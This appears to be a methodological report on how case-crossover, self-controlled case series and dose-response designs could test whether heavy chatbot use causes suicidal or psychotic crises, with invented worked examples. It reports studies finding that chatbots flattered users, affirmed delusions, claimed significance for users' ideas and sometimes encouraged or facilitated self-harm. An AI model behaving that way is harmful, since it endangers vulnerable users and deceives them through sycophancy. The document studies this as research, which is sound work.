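A better comparison group is people who will have the same event later. *Association between venlafaxine use and the risk of withdrawal from nonopioid substances* matched each patient with another whose event came 60 to 180 days afterwards. Such "future cases" probably resemble current ones in the severity and course of their illness. But someone three months away from a crisis has not yet reached the two days before it, so a sharp decline in those two days would still look like an effect of the chatbot.

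### Which hours to compare

The length of the hazard window should match the suspected mechanism. If one conversation can trigger a suicide attempt, six hours may be enough, and a 28-day window would dilute the effect with weeks of irrelevant use. If the harm comes from several nights of lost sleep, six hours is too short.

The distance between the windows also matters. Windows a day apart share most of a person's circumstances, but a conversation on Monday may still be affecting Dana on Tuesday. Researchers often leave a gap to prevent this carry-over, though her life can change more during a longer gap.

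Dana's case shows how awkward it is to choose a control window. Her use rose gradually over six weeks, so a week before the attempt she was already at about two and a half hours a day. If "intensive" means more than two hours, she counts as an intensive user in both windows and drops out of the study. With a control window seven weeks back, when she used the chatbot for about 20 minutes a day, she would count among the 90. But she still had her job then, so the two windows would differ in more than her chatbot use.

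The design's main weakness is that it can miss the effects of gradual exposure. If harm from chatbots builds over days or weeks, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* suggests, an odds ratio of 1 for the last 48 hours would provide little evidence about the effects of the six weeks before them. Comparing crisis rates over a longer follow-up would then be more suitable.

Lasting habits can also create a false effect. *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency* points out that people who never stop taking a drug once they start can change only from unexposed to exposed. Chatbot users who start using it heavily and continue to do so would likewise add to the 90 but never to the 45.

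Habit may also change the size of a real effect. In the heart attack study, the ratio was 107 for people who rarely exercised and 2.4 for those who exercised regularly, so the overall figure of 5.9 described neither group well. Similarly, a person's first three-hour night with a chatbot may carry a different risk from their fortieth.

Dana attempted suicide at 3 a.m., so a calendar-day window would include only the three hours before the attempt. Researchers should instead count back from the hour of the attempt and compare that period with the same hours on the same weekday in an earlier week. They also need to know when she was awake, because someone who is asleep can neither use a chatbot nor attempt suicide. Comparing only waking hours removes this problem, but it also leaves out any harm the chatbot did by keeping her awake.

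Some studies take control days from both before and after the event. *Suicide Around the Anniversary of a Parent's Death in Sweden* used the same weekday in the other weeks of the month of each suicide. This works because the date of an anniversary doesn't depend on whether the person is alive. Chatbot use ends when the user dies and often stops during a hospital stay, so its control windows have to come from before the crisis.

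The design also needs an event with a clear starting time. A suicide attempt usually has one, but a psychotic episode may begin days before the person reaches hospital. A hazard window that ends at admission would then include time when the person was already ill.

### Comparing the chatbot with other things people do at night

Researchers can also ask whether chatbot use rises more before a crisis than some other activity that distress would affect. Björkenstam and colleagues made this kind of active comparison with tricyclics. For Dana, the other activity could be watching videos on her phone. If intensive video watching had an odds ratio of 1.6 in the same 400 people, the chatbot's odds ratio relative to video watching would be 2.0 / 1.6 = 1.25.

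Comparing a drug with another used for the same purpose can remove a large bias. *Overcoming time-varying confounding in self-controlled case series with active comparators* cites a study of heart attacks among people taking proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. Once the researchers compared these drugs with another type of acid-reducing drug, they found no effect.

Videos and chatbots are not close substitutes the way two acid-reducing drugs are. The comparison works only if distress raises use of both equally, but a person who wants to confide in someone at 2 a.m. has more reason to open a chatbot than a video. Videos may also cause harm, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

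Another chatbot would be a closer match. Among people who use two, researchers could compare time spent with a model that often agrees with users' bleak statements about themselves and one that rarely does. This would test the effect of using a safer model instead of the effect of using chatbots in general. People might still choose the more agreeable model on their worst nights, which would bias the comparison.

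### A study that chat logs would allow

No case-crossover study of chatbot use before a suicidal crisis or psychotic episode appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The nearest precedent, *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories*, compared people's searches before 30 suicide attempts with the same people's usual searching. On average, 58 percent of the attempts followed some unusual change, but the kind of change and its timing varied widely. For seven attempts, the change was already visible over a 60-day period. The study shows that people who survive an attempt will share such records, and that a single short window would miss some of these changes.

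A chatbot study would have to recruit people because they had a crisis, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot. The logs researchers have collected so far do not meet this condition. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used logs from people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, and it excluded logs without evidence of delusions. This selection was reasonable for studying how such conversations develop, but it would inflate the odds ratio in a case-crossover study, because people whose heavy use came just before the crisis are the most likely to blame the chatbot.

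A workable version could have these features:

- **Participants:** everyone treated for a suicide attempt in a group of hospitals who agrees to share chat and phone records, with future cases from the same hospitals as the comparison group.
- **Windows:** the 48 hours before the attempt, and the same hours one, two, three and four weeks earlier, with a second analysis of the last six hours.
- **Exposure:** more than two hours of chatbot use a day compared with less than 20 minutes, and, as a separate question, replies that agree with a user's hopeless statements compared with replies that do not.
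- **Other measurements:** sleep, alcohol, mood and other phone use in every window.

Time stamps would be more reliable than patients' memories of two similar days. Mood before an attempt is harder to establish because nobody can measure it afterward. Researchers would have to enrol at-risk people beforehand and question them regularly, with a plan for responding when someone reported being in danger. They would also miss most deaths unless families or coroners released the records.

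Such a study would have to be large. If the true odds ratio were 1.33 and a third of participants changed their use between windows, researchers would need about 1,150 people in crisis to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, before any correction for trends. If 5 percent of enrolled participants attempted suicide within a year, researchers would have to follow about 23,000 people for a year to reach that number.

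Shahn and colleagues conclude that the design is better for testing whether an exposure has any effect than for estimating its size. They show that an estimate can be biased when something persistent, such as a blood clot in the heart attack example, raises the risk in several windows. Two weeks of fragility could cause the same bias. If heavy chatbot use in the first week triggers crises among fragile people, those who reach the second week without a crisis will disproportionately be people who did not use the chatbot heavily in the first, and the odds ratio will be too high.

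Even a finding of no effect is reliable only if distress does not itself change how much people use the AI system. An odds ratio close to 1 with a narrow confidence interval would be evidence against a strong short-term trigger if phone records showed that people had not withdrawn from their phones before the crisis. An odds ratio of 2 would be harder to interpret unless it remained after adjustment for mood and sleep and was clearly higher than the ratio for other phone use.

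## Self-controlled case series: a person's crisis rate on and off heavy use

A self-controlled case series compares a person's crisis rate during heavy use with the same person's rate the rest of the time. Researchers choose a fixed observation period, such as a calendar year, and study people who had at least one crisis in it. They classify each person's days of heavy use as exposed and the other days as unexposed.

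*Relative incidence estimation from case series for vaccine safety evaluation* (Farrington, 1995) introduced the method. *The self-controlled case series method* (Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues, 2005) describes the problem that led to it. British researchers suspected that a measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine was causing meningitis. They had hospital records of the children who fell ill, but no clear count of the population those children came from, so they could not calculate ordinary risks. They confirmed a link with one strain of mumps virus in the vaccine using the cases alone, and the UK changed the vaccines it used.

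### How the baseline risk cancels out

Suppose a person has crises at a rate of λ per day on ordinary days and ρλ on heavy-use days, so that ρ is the rate ratio. The person's observation period contains e₁ heavy-use days and e₀ other days. If the person had one crisis, the chance that it fell on a heavy-use day is

ρλe₁ / (ρλe₁ + λe₀) = ρe₁ / (ρe₁ + e₀).

The baseline rate λ and the person's fixed characteristics cancel, as they do in a case-crossover study. Multiplying the probabilities of each person's observed crisis timing gives the conditional likelihood, called "conditional" because the probabilities are calculated given that everyone in the study had a crisis. The estimate of ρ is the value that makes the observed timing most probable.

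Whitaker, Hocine and Farrington (2009), in *The methodology of self-controlled case series studies*, give the general form. The rate for person i, in age group j and exposure period k, is exp(φᵢ + αⱼ + βₖ), and the person contributes

Lᵢ = product over all j, k of [ eᵢⱼₖ exp(αⱼ + βₖ) / Σ eᵢᵣₛ exp(αᵣ + βₛ) ] ^ nᵢⱼₖ

where e is the number of days, n is the number of crises and the sum covers all of the person's time. In words, this is the chance that each crisis fell in the stretch of time where it did, out of all the stretches where it could have fallen. The person's own level of risk, φ, has dropped out. The α terms allow risk to change with age or season, and exp(β) is the rate ratio for each kind of exposed time.

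A self-controlled case series starts from a person's periods of heavy use and counts crises before, during and after them, whereas a case-crossover study works back from the crisis. The case series also uses the time after a crisis, so observation should not stop when the crisis occurs, as Bots and colleagues point out. The method takes the dates of heavy use as given, so a general rise in chatbot use does not bias it, and researchers need no comparison people to correct for that rise. They do have to allow for anything else that changes the crisis rate over time, such as an exam season.

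The method has a good record with vaccines. Whitaker and colleagues (2009) cite a US study that followed 679,942 children and found 2.83 times the usual rate of fever-related seizures in the second week after MMR vaccination. An English case series of only 952 cases found 3.04 times the usual rate, with a narrower confidence interval. But most children get the vaccine at about the age the official schedule recommends, regardless of how they are doing that week, while people choose when to use a chatbot and may do so because they are having a bad week.

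### A worked example with 120 people

Suppose that 120 people each had one suicidal crisis during a year, and that each had 30 days of heavy use (more than two hours a day) and 335 days of lighter use. These numbers are invented. Twenty of the crises fell on heavy-use days and 100 on the others:

rate ratio = (20/30) / (100/335) = 2.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 3.6.

The likelihood gives the same answer, because 30ρ / (30ρ + 335) equals 20/120 when ρ is 2.23. Heavy use seems to have more than doubled the crisis rate.

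Now suppose 18 of the 100 other crises happened in the 30 days before heavy use began. Counting those days separately leaves a baseline of 82 crises in 305 days.

| Period | Days per person | Crises | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before heavy use | 30 | 18 | 2.23 |
| Heavy use | 30 | 20 | 2.48 |
| All other days | 305 | 82 | 1 |

The crisis rate had already more than doubled before heavy use began, so most of the apparent effect was already present by then. At the baseline rate, about 8 crises would have occurred in each 30-day window, so the excess was 10 before heavy use and 12 during it. The ratio for heavy use rises from 2.23 to 2.48 only because the baseline no longer includes the 18 earlier crises.

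Comparing the two windows directly gives 20/18, or 1.11, with a confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.1. Even a precise figure would leave open what heavy use did, which depends on these people's underlying trajectory:

- If their risk would have returned to the baseline, 8 crises would have happened anyway and heavy use added 12.
- If their risk would have stayed as high as in the previous month, 18 would have happened anyway and heavy use added 2.
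- If their risk would have kept rising, to 25 crises, heavy use prevented 5.

Anyone who calculates the probability of causation from the ratio has to choose between these trajectories, knowingly or not. A ratio of 2.48 gives a probability of 60 percent, and a ratio of 1.11 gives 10 percent.

Dana's use passed two hours a day in the fourth week after she lost her job, so the job loss falls within the 30 days before her heavy use began. Her attempt would count among the 20. If someone lost a job, attempted suicide a week later and began using a chatbot heavily two weeks after that, the attempt would count among the 18.

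Researchers can also analyze the days after heavy use ends separately from the baseline. An unusually low crisis rate in those days would suggest that heavy use had brought forward crises that would have happened anyway. A high rate might mean that the harm outlasted the use, in which case counting those days as baseline would make the ratio of the heavy-use rate to the baseline rate too low.

### Methylphenidate and suicide attempts

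The best precedent is a study of methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Man, Coghill and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Risk of Suicide Attempts With Methylphenidate Treatment*, used Hong Kong medical records to identify 25,629 people aged 6 to 25 who took the drug between 2001 and 2015. Of these, 154 had a first recorded suicide attempt in that time. The rate during treatment was 9.27 attempts per 10,000 patient-years.

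| Period | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days before treatment | 6.55 | 3.37 to 12.72 |
| First 90 days of treatment | 3.91 | 1.62 to 9.42 |
| Later treatment | 1.35 | 0.77 to 2.38 |

The middle row shows a nearly fourfold risk of a suicide attempt after patients started methylphenidate, but the risk was even higher before treatment began. When Man and colleagues compared the first 90 days of treatment with the 90 days before it, the ratio was 0.78. They suggest that emerging psychiatric symptoms led patients to see a doctor, who then decided to start ADHD treatment. They conclude that the results do not support a causal link between the drug and suicide attempts.

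That explanation fits the order of events well, but the data do not rule out some early harm, because the confidence interval for the 0.78 runs from 0.26 to 2.35. A falling risk could also hide a harmful effect if the patients' symptoms would have eased quickly without the drug.

The evidence on psychosis is somewhat clearer. *Methylphenidate and the risk of psychotic disorders and hallucinations in children* applied the same design to 103 first psychotic events among 20,586 young patients in Hong Kong. Compared with other times, the rate of these events was 4.64 times as high before the first prescription and about the same during treatment (rate ratio 1.02).

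A similar check would be less reliable for chatbots. Getting a prescription takes an appointment and often a wait, so a worsening illness has time to show up in the records before treatment starts. But Dana can open a chatbot within minutes of feeling worse. If her distress and heavy use begin on the same night, her crisis rate in the previous 30 days may look normal even though distress caused both the use and the crisis.

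### Which unexposed days serve as the baseline

A much larger study shows how much the result can depend on the period before exposure. Adams, Meraz and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacotherapies for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder and Risk of Suicidal Behavior*, examined US insurance claims for 830,352 people who took ADHD drugs, of whom 7,940 had a recorded emergency visit or hospital stay for a suicide attempt or self-harm. The study used a closely related within-person analysis to compare time on each drug with three baselines. The table gives the odds ratios.

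| Drug | Untreated time, without the 60 days before treatment | All untreated time | Only the 60 days before treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Atomoxetine | 1.17 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Alpha-2 agonists | 1.31 | 0.97 | 0.44 |

With the same patients and events, each drug can look slightly harmful, neutral or strongly protective, depending on which column is used. Adams and colleagues prefer the estimates in the left-hand column, but leave open whether the small increases there come from the drugs or from distress that continued after treatment began. They note that three earlier studies found a lower suicide risk during stimulant treatment but assumed a constant risk across all untreated time.

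Epocrates' *As ADHD prescriptions climb, real-world benefits fail to keep pace* (2025) summarises a Swedish case series of 247,420 people in which self-harm was 15 to 23 percent less frequent during medicated periods. The drugs may account for less of that difference if the unmedicated periods include the troubled weeks before treatment.

Adams and colleagues also ran the analysis on appendicitis, which ADHD drugs should not affect. Appendicitis was also more common in the 60 days before stimulant treatment, so contact with emergency care may itself lead to a prescription. A chatbot study could use the same test. If appendicitis were also more common before heavy use, being ill and stuck at home might explain part of the rise in use.

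### When a crisis changes later use

The standard method requires that a crisis not affect the person's later exposure. Chatbot use very likely violates this requirement. Dana spent two weeks in hospital without her phone, and a teenager's parents might delete the account after a crisis. Other people may turn to a chatbot because of the crisis. The people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed used AI to fill the gaps between contacts with human support, and the weeks after leaving hospital could be such a gap.

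People's reactions to a crisis bias the result in opposite directions. If people avoid chatbots after a crisis, fewer crises will fall just before a spell of heavy use, and heavy use will look more dangerous than it is. If a crisis leads people to use chatbots more, more crises will fall just before heavy use and raise the baseline rate, so heavy use will look safer than it is. The 18 early crises in the worked example could have led to the heavy use, or a worsening condition could have led to both. Daily records would help separate these explanations by showing whether a person's use began to rise before or after the crisis.

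Plotting events by the number of days before or after exposure can reveal whether the events affect when people are exposed. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* used such a plot and found fewer hospital admissions than expected in the 28 days before vaccination, a sign that ill people were putting off the vaccine. The study therefore counted those 28 days separately.

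That remedy can cause bias. *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies* (Whitaker, Weldeselassie and Farrington, 2026) gives an example with 100 days of observation, a 10-day risk period and an exposure with no effect, so the correct ratio is 1. If an event in the 10 days before a planned exposure delays the exposure past the end of the study, the standard method gives 1.125, and adding a separate 10-day pre-exposure window corrects this to 1. If the event delays the exposure by only 10 days, the standard method gives the correct ratio, and adding the window lowers it to 0.89.

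They also show that the relative bias from such delays cannot exceed x / (b − d − x), where x is how long people put off exposure after an event, b is the observation period and d is the risk period. If people in the worked example avoided heavy use for up to 30 days after a crisis, the bias would be at most 30 / (365 − 30 − 30), or about 10 percent, so avoidance alone could not produce a ratio of 2.23. The limit does not apply when early symptoms change exposure before the event, which is the more serious worry with chatbots.

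Another remedy is to begin each person's observation on the first day of heavy use, which removes any influence of earlier crises. It suits people who have only one spell of heavy use, and it discards everyone whose crisis came before that spell. If half of the 82 baseline crises in the worked example happened before heavy use, 59 of the 120 people would drop out. The study would also lose the 30 days of data that suggested reverse causation.

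A modified version of the model ignores any exposure after the event. Whitaker and colleagues (2026) applied it to 174 people in Italy with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which causes muscle weakness. Only one of them had a flu vaccine after falling ill, which suggests that doctors advised against it. The estimated rate of the illness in the second week after vaccination was 8.0 times the baseline with the standard method and 5.8 times with the modified version. The modification works only when the exposure's effect ends after a limited time. It would also ignore Dana's chatbot records from after she left hospital.

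### Deaths and repeated attempts

Death breaks another of the method's rules, that the event must not cut the observation short. Suppose someone begins 30 days of heavy use on day 301 of the year and dies on day 310. The records show heavy use on 10 of 310 days, instead of the 30 of 365 they would have shown if the person had lived. This makes heavy use a smaller share of the person's recorded time, so a death during it pushes the rate ratio up too far. Someone who dies in March, before heavy use that would have come in June, has no exposed time and adds nothing to the comparison. Losing these unexposed deaths raises the ratio further.

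Statisticians have built models for fatal outcomes, but these work only in certain circumstances. Studying attempts that people survived is simpler. Peng, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this for a group of diabetes drugs in *Use of GLP-1 receptor agonists and risks of suicide attempts or self-harm*, using 642 cases from Hong Kong, Taiwan and the UK. The rate of suicide attempts or self-harm during treatment was 0.67 times the rate at other times. This approach cannot measure any effect on deaths. If an exposure made attempts more likely to be fatal, a study of survivors could even make the exposure look safer.

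Some survivors will die later in the observation period. *Acute‐Phase Interventions After Self‐Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence* cites a suicide rate of about 439 per 100,000 person-years in the year after self-harm, with the highest risk in the first month. At that rate, suicide would end observation early for about one survivor in 230 over a year, too few to change most results much. When Peng and colleagues left out everyone who died during their study, the ratio was 0.66, almost the same as before.

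The method treats a person's repeated events as independent, which is a problem here because one suicide attempt makes another more likely. Whitaker and colleagues (2009) illustrate the problem with 44 hospital admissions for a bleeding disorder among 35 children, one of whom was admitted five times. The admission rate 15 to 28 days after MMR vaccination was 5.95 times the baseline when all admissions were counted, and 7.19 times when only each child's first was counted.

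The usual solution is to count only first events, but this requires those events to be rare, which may not be true of people at very high risk. If one in five people in a group would attempt suicide during the year, by December nearly a fifth of the group could no longer have a first attempt. First attempts would become less frequent over the year even if nobody's risk changed, so heavy use late in the year would look safer than it was.

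### Outcomes and records for a chatbot study

The method suits sudden events with a reliable date, such as emergency visits, non-fatal suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions. A slow worsening of depression has no such date. Psychosis may begin days before admission, so researchers would have to estimate its onset from clinical notes.

Voluntary reports, such as those sent to the Human Line Project, would inflate the ratio because people are more likely to report crises that came soon after heavy use. They would bias a case-crossover study in the same way. Whitaker and colleagues (2009) rule out voluntary reports of drug reactions for this reason, and advise taking exposure histories from a source that does not depend on the date of the event.

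A self-controlled case series of chatbot use would link company usage logs to health records. Hospitals or insurers would identify everyone in a defined population who had a crisis, including people who had never used a chatbot, whose crises help show how risk changes with age and season. Companies would supply each person's daily minutes of use for the whole study period, before and after the crisis. They would need to release messages only if the study defined dose by message content. A death register would show who died before the period ended.

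The link would have to cover all of a person's accounts on every major chatbot, since someone who switched between products would otherwise seem to have stopped using them. It would also have to include deleted conversations, or at least their time stamps. If people tend to delete their history after a crisis, the missing days will look like days without use.

No self-controlled case series of chatbot use and suicidal or psychotic crises appears to have been published as of early December 2026. A study with the same 30 days of heavy use per person would need about 1,100 crises to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rate ratio of 1.33, according to a formula from Whitaker and colleagues (2009). It would need about 9,000 to detect a difference as small as the one between 20 crises during heavy use and 18 just before it.

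## Dose-response in usage logs

Self-controlled designs divide a person's time into heavy use and everything else. A dose-response analysis tests whether harm becomes more common as exposure increases, and company logs record exposure in enough detail to attempt one. Epidemiologists treat a rising curve, one of the Bradford Hill criteria, as some evidence of causation. This reasoning works well for exposures like asbestos dust, because early lung disease does not cause workers to breathe in more dust, but distress can easily cause a person to use a chatbot more often.

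### Four measures of dose

The dose is the amount or intensity of exposure. The table gives four ways to measure it, with invented values for Dana's sixth week.

| Dose | Dana's sixth week | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 180 | What she and the chatbot wrote |
| Messages sent | 600 | Their length and content |
| Nights of use after midnight | 6 of 7 | Whether she would have been awake anyway |
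| Share of replies affirming a false belief | 12 of 600, or 12 of 20 | How often she raised the belief |

The last row has two values because the share depends on the denominator. Dana called herself a burden in 20 messages, and the chatbot agreed in 12 of its 600 replies. That is 2 percent of all its replies, but 60 percent of its replies to those 20 messages. The 60 percent figure is better for comparing chatbots, but the count of 12 may matter more for estimating how the replies affected Dana.

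Each measure also needs a defined time period. Dana's use on her last night, her six-week total and the years she has had an account are different doses, and a study can find an effect of one but not another.

### How reverse causation alone produces a rising curve

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a chatbot has no effect on anyone and that people use it more when they feel worse. People who are coping use it for 20 minutes a day and have a 1 percent risk of a suicide attempt over six weeks. Those who are struggling use it for 60 minutes and have a 3 percent risk, and those in crisis use it for 180 minutes and have a 9 percent risk. The risk triples each time the minutes triple. A researcher who saw only the minutes and the attempts would find a clear dose-response curve, even though the chatbot caused none of the attempts.

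Adjusting for how people felt at the start of the study removes only the differences that existed then. Dana was fairly well before she lost her job. If she grew hopeless in week three and her use rose in week four, adjusting for her starting score would not account for either change.

Measuring content instead of time does not avoid the problem. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) linked 187,093 conversations from 766 people to their scores on a depression questionnaire. ChatGPT agreed uncritically somewhat more often with people who had at least moderate symptoms (an average rating of 1.58 versus 1.42), but the difference did not hold up after they adjusted for topic, model, date and the users' characteristics. People with more symptoms sought support more often, and agreement is common in such conversations whoever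 the user is.

Night use has the same weakness. People with more symptoms had 14.2 percent of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7 percent for the others. Sehgal and colleagues list insomnia, rumination and shift work among the possible reasons, but measured none of them.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies of 2025

The first large studies of dose came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which analysed ordinary use of ChatGPT and ran a four-week trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, affection towards the chatbot and dependence on it. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on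 at least one day.

The power users' conversations contained more of these emotional signs on every measure. But most of the roughly 6,000 power users almost never triggered a typical classifier, and the signs were concentrated in the top tenth. Over time, most people's rates stayed flat or fell, while a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues say they knew too little about these users to tell whether the chatbot or events in their lives had caused the rise.

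For the trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomized two things:

- **Mode:** text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice.
- **Task:** personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice.

Participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the five minutes, so the trial's dose-response result is observational. Those who spent more time ended the trial lonelier, socialized less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use of the chatbot, after adjustment for their earlier scores. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialized less at the start went on to use the chatbot longer, which is what reverse causation would produce, though the correlation was weak (−0.09). Time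 spent correlated more strongly with the change in socializing (−0.217), but it still accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in that change.

The randomized part of the trial gives firmer evidence about what affects the dose. People assigned the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day and people assigned text averaged 4.35, so the product's design raised use by about 40 percent. This complicates the trial's main comparison, in which voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time. If the voice itself prolongs conversations, text users who reach six minutes without it may have been lonelier or more attached to begin with. Adjusting for time spent, which the assigned mode affects, loses some of randomization's protection against such differences.

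The two studies also show that data from ordinary use can mislead about cause. On the platform, most of the emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more of these signs. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional engagement choose voice.

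The trial had no group without AI. Average loneliness and socializing both fell over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain this. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study, and nobody knows how the others fared. The heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, less than a sixth of Dana's three hours, so the trial has no data on the kind of heavy use that appears in clinical reports.

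### What later studies of dose found

One experiment came close to supplying the missing group. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended.

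Zhao and colleagues found that people's usual daily minutes of ChatGPT use made no measurable difference to how much they benefited from stopping. If each extra minute added to loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most. However, the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, which would fit a slow change in habits. But the study did not randomize how long people had been using ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ from others in many ways.

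Studies that followed people for a year cannot fully separate the effect of chatbot use on loneliness from the effect of loneliness on chatbot use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries and found that the direction depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more use later, but use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

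Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start had no direct association with well-being at the end. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy use at the end was associated with lower well-being. Because the second survey measured both at the same time, people who were already doing badly may have been using the service more.

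These results concern loneliness and well-being in general groups of users. None measures how the risk of a suicidal crisis or a psychotic episode changes with dose.

### Nineteen people's transcripts

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led group examined the content of about 390,000 messages from 4,761 conversations. The chats were supplied by nineteen people with signs of delusions or by their families. One of the nineteen died by suicide. Where the model was known, most of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

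The researchers defined 28 message features, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and had a language model check every message for them. The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70 percent of their messages, and in 37.5 percent they said that the user or the ideas under discussion had some grand significance. All nineteen users came to treat the chatbot as sentient.

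Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, which two researchers checked by hand. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. For users' violent thoughts, the paper gives two conflicting rates of encouragement, 17 and 33 percent.

After either side sent a message expressing romantic interest, the conversation went on more than twice as long as it otherwise would have from that point. Affectionate replies may keep people talking, in which case the minutes used to measure dose are partly an effect of content. It may also be that people who already plan to talk for a long time turn to romance. The researchers leave both possibilities open.

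In a third Stanford study, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people and had other models answer the same user messages. The original chatbots had shown delusion-promoting behaviour in 86 percent of the replies tested for it, compared with 16 percent for GPT-5.4. Some of that gap exists because the researchers chose stretches in which the original replies were bad. When GPT-4o answered the same messages afresh, its rate was only 50 percent.

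Moore and colleagues also found a dose-response relationship in the chatbots' behavior. Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate at which the chatbots failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Because the replies get worse, long conversations can be riskier than short ones even if each minute of talk has the same effect on the user.

The method can show that a safer reply was available, which helps specify the alternative in a causal claim. The test can't measure that reply's effect on the user, because the next message is always the one the user wrote to the original chatbot.

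### Four pathways of influence

In the remaining Stanford study, *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) asked whether the chatbots' replies influenced the users. They used the transcripts of the same nineteen people and marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. In total, 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' did.

They then built a latent-state model, which tracks quantities nobody observes directly, in this case four running totals of influence. A message that endorses a delusion adds to a total, which then fades with each turn. The table gives each pathway's average strength, its half-life, and the influence that had typically built up by the time of a given message.

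| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average built-up influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User to the same user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A turn is one message from whoever is on the receiving end. Strength and built-up influence are in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a message endorses a delusion divided by the chance that it does not. The running total z follows the rule

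new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u),

where u is the number of delusional messages since the last turn and λ sets how fast the influence fades. Multiplying z by β gives the change in the log-odds.

In this example, a chatbot sends a single message endorsing a delusion to a user with the average values in the model. The user's starting chance of endorsing a delusion in any message is 4.8 percent. For this pathway, λ is 0.86, so e^(−λ) is 0.423. If neither side endorses a delusion again, the effect fades as follows.

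| User's message | z | β × z | Odds multiplied by | Chance of endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First after the reply | 0.423 | 0.53 | 1.70 | 7.9% |
| Second | 0.179 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 6.0% |
| Third | 0.076 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 5.3% |

Repeated doses add up. If the chatbot endorsed the delusion in every reply, z would level off at about 0.73 and the user's chance at about 11 percent, not counting any influence of the user's own messages on later ones.

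A user's delusional message at first affects the chatbot more than a chatbot's delusional message affects the user. It raises the log-odds of a delusional reply by about 1.25, 0.28 and 0.06 over the chatbot's next three replies, and by the third turn its effect is the smaller of the two. The largest cumulative influence was that of chatbots on their own later messages. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had already written.

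The user-to-chatbot pathway is also a form of reverse causation, because a firmer belief brings the user a higher dose of agreement.

To test whether the chatbot influenced the user, Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot-to-user pathway and fitted the model again. The version with influence both ways fitted better. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures the improvement, was 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom (the three extra quantities in the fuller model), and chance alone would almost never produce a value above about 16. The statistic is so large mainly because there were so many messages. On average across some 181,000 user messages, what the user wrote was only about 0.8 percent more probable under the fuller model.

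### What the transcript model can establish

The test is based on an idea from the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if the past of both series predicts the second's future better than the second's past alone. Barometer readings pass this test for storms, although they don't cause them. Mehta and colleagues state that such precedence is necessary but not sufficient for causation, and that hidden confounding can produce it.

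The yes-or-no labels make hidden confounding likely when a user only hints at a delusion. Suppose a user writes that strange coincidences keep happening, and the labelling system marks the message as not delusional. The chatbot replies that the coincidences are signs meant for the user, and the user agrees. The model attributes influence to the chatbot because a delusional reply came before a delusional message. But the user may have believed in the signs from the start, and the chatbot may have been responding to the hint.

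Errors in the labels make this worse. Judged against the majority view of three human raters, the system found 80 percent of the users' delusional messages, and a third of the user messages it marked as delusional were not. The raters agreed only moderately with one another. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every label as correct.

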